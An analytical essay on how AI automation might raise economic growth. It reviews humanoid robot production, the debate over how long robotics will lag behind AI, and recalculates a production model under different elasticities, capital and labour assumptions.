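Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a low base. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives figures of 19,100 and 22,000 from two other research firms, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance for Chinese makers alone. Liao (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the head of another Chinese industry body put the country's shipments above 40,000.

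Shipment figures don't measure how much useful work the robots do. Liao describes manufacturers using them on pilot factory lines, and Cotra, the more optimistic of the two debaters, agrees that today's humanoids are not very useful. According to Binder, the best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

Humanoid prices are already near the level his calculation assumes. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year and took in about $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 per robot, or less if some of the revenue came from other products. However, customers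 can't yet buy a robot at that price that replaces a worker.

Tesla's progress illustrates the difference. The company has started building its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, on a production line with a planned capacity of a million robots a year. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that customers could receive robots next year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the wait to problems with the hands, durability and AI, and finds that XPeng and Boston Dynamics have the same problems. In December, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said large-scale production could begin around the end of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

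Yi (2026) writes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, a Chinese report on Tesla's October earnings call, that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the slowest supplier limits output. Most of the electromechanical design is settled, but the hand still has problems with custom gears, structure and long-term reliability. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots mainly so that they can practise tasks and generate training data.

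### Obstacles that more intelligence may not remove

Tesla's practice robots support the first reply to Binder and Forethought, that robot skills need data from the physical world. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists of what hands feel when they grip something. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have the sensors to collect such data. She also mentions the counterargument that robots could use other sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Forethought adds that simulations could often replace physical experiments in robotics. Simulation would save time only where it reproduces contact and friction accurately enough.

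Lee's second reply is about durability. A prototype that runs for two hours on a battery and needs repairs after a few days can't compete with a person who works for decades. Engineers learn what wears out by running machines until they fail, which takes time even when many robots run at once.

Lee also argues from experience that physical technologies spread slowly. Six years ago he saw Starship's delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but the robots aren't everywhere, probably because of repairs, the need for maintenance staff and thin profit margins. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the last 1 percent would take. Better AI would have helped Waymo more than Starship, whose robots needed no major breakthrough.

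Much industrial knowledge isn't written down. Lee doubts that outsiders with all the textbooks could quickly restart the world's chip factories if their staff disappeared. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more general AI could learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

Cotra and Lee forecast very different dates for "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI and robots that could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within 10 years, with cognitive and physical automation advancing in parallel. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. According to Cotra, Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years, which would leave about four decades between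 that point and his median date. The robotics lag could end much sooner, because robots can undercut human wages in most physical jobs long before they can do without people entirely.

Manufacturing explains only a small part of Lee's 50 years. He allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. If the world makes about 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubles output every year, it will have built 100 million within 11 years and a billion within about 14. Replacing the hours of all 60 million Americans in non-cognitive jobs would take only about 14 million robots, if each worked around the clock at a person's pace. Most of Lee's 50 years must therefore be the wait for a robot good enough to mass-produce, and AI researchers could shorten that wait.

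### Explosive growth from automated AI research

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning it keeps accelerating, if two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one loop, better software helps other fields, and in the other, higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Explosive growth therefore doesn't require machines to do most physical work at the start, but if there are bottlenecks, the automation of further tasks must advance fast enough to overcome them. A robotics lag of decades could make it too slow.

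### What a lag of decades requires

Like the growth projections, AI's ability to shorten the wait for robots depends on the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work, in this case within research. In one calculation, Forethought sets this elasticity at 1 and gives cognitive work a weight of 70 percent, based on labour's share of research spending. The other 30 percent represents laboratories, equipment and physical labour. Because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, ten times the total effort makes progress only 5.6 times as fast.

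The table applies these numbers to robotics, assuming that an adequate robot is 30 years away at today's pace of research and that AI multiplies the cognitive effort by a thousand. Each entry is the number of years the research would then take.

| σ within research | Physical side of research unchanged | Physical side tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

At Forethought's elasticity of 1, the research takes less than a year, which is hard to believe for machines that have to survive years of use. At 0.5, the value in several of the growth models, it takes 12 years if the number of laboratories, test robots and technicians stays the same. But robotics is a small industry, so tripling all of these would use a tiny part of the economy's resources, and firms would have good reason to pay for it once robots were the main limit on output. After the research,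 building the robots in large numbers would add several years.

It is therefore much less plausible to assume a fixed amount of physical research than a fixed number of physical workers in the whole economy. The stronger reason to expect a long lag is that some trials must be run one after another. In one version of Forethought's model, extra researchers soon have little to do but wait for the next experiment. Even then, ten million times as much research effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, though this version leaves out equipment shortages.

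The research alone would take 30 years despite AI's help only if robotics were very far off. With σ at 0.5, an adequate robot would have to be about 74 years away at today's pace if the physical side of research didn't grow, and about 170 years away if it tripled. Laws against robots could also prolong the lag, although Binder expects competition between countries to defeat most bans.

The remaining possibility is that AI does most office jobs but can't do original robotics research. That fits the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which AI does about half of all cognitive work, but not Barnett's or Kording and Marinescu's projections, in which AI does all of it. Under those projections, a lag of decades is possible only if AI that can do a robotics engineer's desk work still can't greatly speed up robotics, because progress is limited by physical trials and more money, machines and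 people can't speed up the trials much.

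## One economy recalculated under different assumptions

The projections described so far differ in several assumptions at once, so this section changes one assumption at a time in a single economy to show which matters most. The spending shares come from Korinek and colleagues' model, in which 40 percent of spending goes to tasks done by capital (machines, buildings and computers), 37.4 percent to cognitive labour and 22.6 percent to physical labour. Physical labour here means every occupation outside their cognitive group. The results are new calculations from their published equations and don't appear in their paper.

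The paper's scenarios stop in 2030, when AI does at most half of all cognitive work. The explorer on Anthropic's website lets readers enter their own predictions, but only for the same period. This calculation goes further by assuming that AI supplies unlimited cognitive work at no cost and that robots never take over physical work.

### Three ceilings

Let K, C and P be the quantities of capital, cognitive work and physical work, each equal to 1 today. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, output as a multiple of today's is

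Y = 1 / (0.400/K + 0.374/C + 0.226/P).

**Nothing else adjusts.** When C becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero. Output rises to 1 / (0.400 + 0.226), or 1.6 times today's level. The former cognitive workers are idle in this case.

**All workers move to physical work.** The physical occupations employ 37.6 percent of workers today. If they employed everyone, P would rise to 1/0.376, or 2.66, and output would be 1 / (0.400 + 0.226/2.66), or 2.1 times today's level.

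**Capital expands too.** Investors now add machines and buildings until the return on capital is back at its original level. In this production function, that happens when capital has grown by the same factor as output. Setting K equal to Y gives Y = 0.600 / (0.226/2.66), or 7.1.

Moving the workers adds little to output by itself because they have to share the same machines and buildings. Wages end up 40 percent lower than today, while the net return on capital rises from 6.5 to 44 percent a year. With labor so cheap and capital so expensive, firms would probably replace some machines with workers, using shovels instead of excavators. The calculation doesn't allow for this, so it somewhat understates output and wages in the second case.

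A return of 44 percent would also attract heavy investment, so a fixed capital stock is plausible only for a short time. The usual textbook assumption is the opposite extreme, that the return is unchanged in the long run. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, argue that the return stays higher but that the capital stock also grows. In their model, families sometimes lose or spend their fortunes, so the economy holds more wealth only if the return stays higher. They estimate that the return to wealth in the United States has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, which fits their view that automation raises returns.

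The table gives output for different combinations of capital supply and worker movement, with σ still at 0.5. A higher supply elasticity means capital expands more readily.

| Displaced workers who move | Capital fixed | Supply elasticity 1 | Supply elasticity 3 | Return unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Half | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| All | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

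The two adjustments reinforce each other. Moving everyone raises output by 29 percent if capital is fixed, but by 166 percent if capital keeps up. Wages after everyone moves also rise more when capital is plentiful, by 2.5-fold at an elasticity of 1 and 7.1-fold if the return on capital is unchanged.

Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 3, which gives four fifths of the largest gain. An unchanged return is harder to justify for the United States. Korinek and colleagues describe it as the case of a small economy that can borrow from the rest of the world, and the United States is a large economy. If other countries automated cognitive work at the same time, they would compete with it for the same savings.

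The figure of 7.1 also depends on Korinek and colleagues' broad definition of cognitive work. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages. If cognitive workers earned that share of wages and made up the same share of the workforce, output could rise to at most 3.4 times today's level. The definition matters much more here than it did with capital and physical labour fixed.

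### Changing the elasticity of substitution

Korinek and colleagues' value of 0.5 comes from an estimate of how easily three broad groups of occupations replace one another. They note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The next table repeats the three cases for other values.

| σ | Nothing else adjusts | All workers move | Capital expands too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
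| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 96 | about 18,000 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Even at a σ of 0.2, which matches the calculation in Jones's essay, output more than triples if both workers and capital adjust. A low σ therefore explains only part of the difference between Jones's 19 percent gain and the multiples in other projections, and much of it comes from what he holds fixed.

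When σ is exactly 1, each tenfold increase in cognitive work multiplies output by 2.4 if capital is fixed, and by 4.2 if capital grows just enough to keep its return unchanged.

These results also assume that σ stays the same however far cognitive work expands. Substitution might be easy at first, as customers spend more on accounting and less on building, but become harder later because even accounting firms need some offices, repairs and deliveries. In that case, projections that use a high σ measured from small changes would overstate the eventual gain.

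### From ceilings to growth rates

The next table shows the three gains at σ = 0.5 as average growth rates. These rates are in addition to the 2 percent a year assumed without AI.

| Case | Output, multiple of the no-AI path | Extra growth over ten years, percent a year | Extra growth over thirty years, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else adjusts | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| All workers move | 2.1 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
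| Capital expands too | 7.1 | 19.6 | 6.5 |

Like the Anthropic Institute's growth rates, these are changes in logarithms. The 19.6 percent is about 21.6 percent in ordinary annual terms.

Explosive growth usually means growth of at least 30 percent a year. For total growth to average 30 percent, the economy would have to achieve the sevenfold gain within about eight years, the doubling within three, or the smallest gain within two. Growth would then fall back towards 2 percent unless robots arrived or research accelerated. If adoption followed an S-curve, growth could briefly reach 30 percent if the middle four fifths of the sevenfold gain (measured in logarithms) took about nine years.

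Building the capital that quickly would be very difficult. The economy would have to invest about 92 percent of its output to keep the capital stock at 3.5 times annual output while output grew sevenfold in ten years, on top of ordinary growth. If the sevenfold growth took thirty years instead, it would have to invest 47 percent, compared with 24 percent without AI.

A more realistic version keeps investment at 24 percent of output. If cognitive work became free overnight and every displaced worker changed jobs immediately, output would jump to 2.1 times its no-AI path. It would reach 3.4 times that path after ten years and 5.5 times after thirty, and eventually approach 7.1 times. The extra growth would average 12 percent a year over the first decade, but more than half of it would come from the initial jump, which no real economy could make overnight.

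Saving limits growth more than construction time does here. Erdil and Besiroglu add delays of a few years between investment and usable capital to a model in which AI can replace labour throughout the economy, and find that this lowers growth only slightly. Delays matter less because they postpone the benefit of an investment, while low saving reduces the amount that firms can build in any year.

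### Which assumptions cause the disagreement

The middle case assumes that σ is 0.5, half of the displaced workers find physical jobs, the supply elasticity of capital is 3, and the gain takes twenty years. Output then reaches 4.1 times what it would be without AI, and growth is 7.1 percentage points a year higher. Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others at their middle values.

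| Assumption | Lower setting | Extra growth, points a year | Higher setting | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Displaced workers who move | none | 4.4 | all | 8.7 |
| Capital supply | fixed | 3.2 | return unchanged | 7.9 |
| Time taken | 30 years | 4.7 | 10 years | 14.2 |
| Cognitive work AI takes over | half | 2.6 | all (middle case) | 7.1 |

The upper value of σ, 0.7, is the top of the range that Jones and Tonetti cite for substitution between capital and labour. Within these limits, σ and the speed of the change affect growth about equally, and each can triple the growth rate. Worker movement has the smallest effect, doubling the rate.

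Combining the settings in the first four rows reproduces nearly the whole range of published projections. If σ is 0.2, capital is fixed, no workers move and the change takes thirty years, AI adds 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. If σ is 0.7, capital expands at an unchanged return, all workers move and the change takes ten years, it adds almost 33 points. Both cases assume unlimited cognitive work and no robots, so forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do could still differ by a factor of about 80 in how much growth they expect it to add.

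Forecasts like Acemoglu's are low for a different reason. They assume that AI takes over little work and saves only part of the cost of that work. In the last row, AI does half of all cognitive work but produces well under half of the extra growth that would come from automating all of it, because the people still needed for the other half remain a bottleneck, as in Jones's argument about weak links.

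If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling for the other assumptions to raise or lower, and growth depends on how fast firms can add computing power and capital. Barnett's preferred projection assumes σ is in this range, which is why his disagreement with Jones is mainly about σ.

### What the calculation leaves out

**Land, energy and materials.** The model treats everything that isn't labour as capital that investors can expand. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who expect natural limits to stop rapid growth rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. For a rough estimate, suppose 5 of the 40 percent spent on capital pays for land and other resources that can't expand. At σ = 0.5, the largest gain falls from 7.1 to 4.8 times today's output. If 10 of the 40 percent does, it falls to 3.8. The first two cases don't change, since they already hold all capital fixed. Energy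 is less clearly fixed than land, because firms can build more power stations, but they need time, sites and materials to do so.

**Retraining.** Moving everyone out of cognitive work would require about 100 million Americans to change occupation. In Korinek and colleagues' data for 2010 to 2019, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job took one outside the cognitive occupations. The share was 28 percent for sales and office workers and 10 percent for managers and professionals. These figures probably understate how many would eventually move, because those workers could return to similar work and workers in this scenario couldn't. Even so, the figures make a complete move within ten years unlikely. The calculation also treats a former lawyer as being as productive on a building site as an experienced builder.

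**New goods.** The economy in this model can only produce more of what it produces today, in a mixture set by σ. People might instead spend their higher incomes on new things that need little physical work, such as personal AI tutoring or elaborate virtual worlds, which would raise the ceiling. But new goods could also create new bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are complements, adding another essential task can reduce output, so they model inventions as better ways of doing existing tasks.

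**Faster invention.** Epoch AI also leaves faster invention out of its estimates and calls them conservative for that reason. It matters much more here than in the scenarios for 2030, because a sevenfold increase in GDP pays for a sevenfold increase in research. In Korinek and colleagues' equation for innovation, 1 percent more research eventually raises the stock of ideas by 0.35 percent, and ideas make every remaining worker more productive. If the sevenfold gain takes ten years and capital continues to expand at an unchanged return, total growth is still about 8 percent a year at the end of that decade and about 4 percent a decade later. Output eventually approaches 20 times what it would have been without AI. That figure excludes robots and any new ideas that help machines take over physical work.
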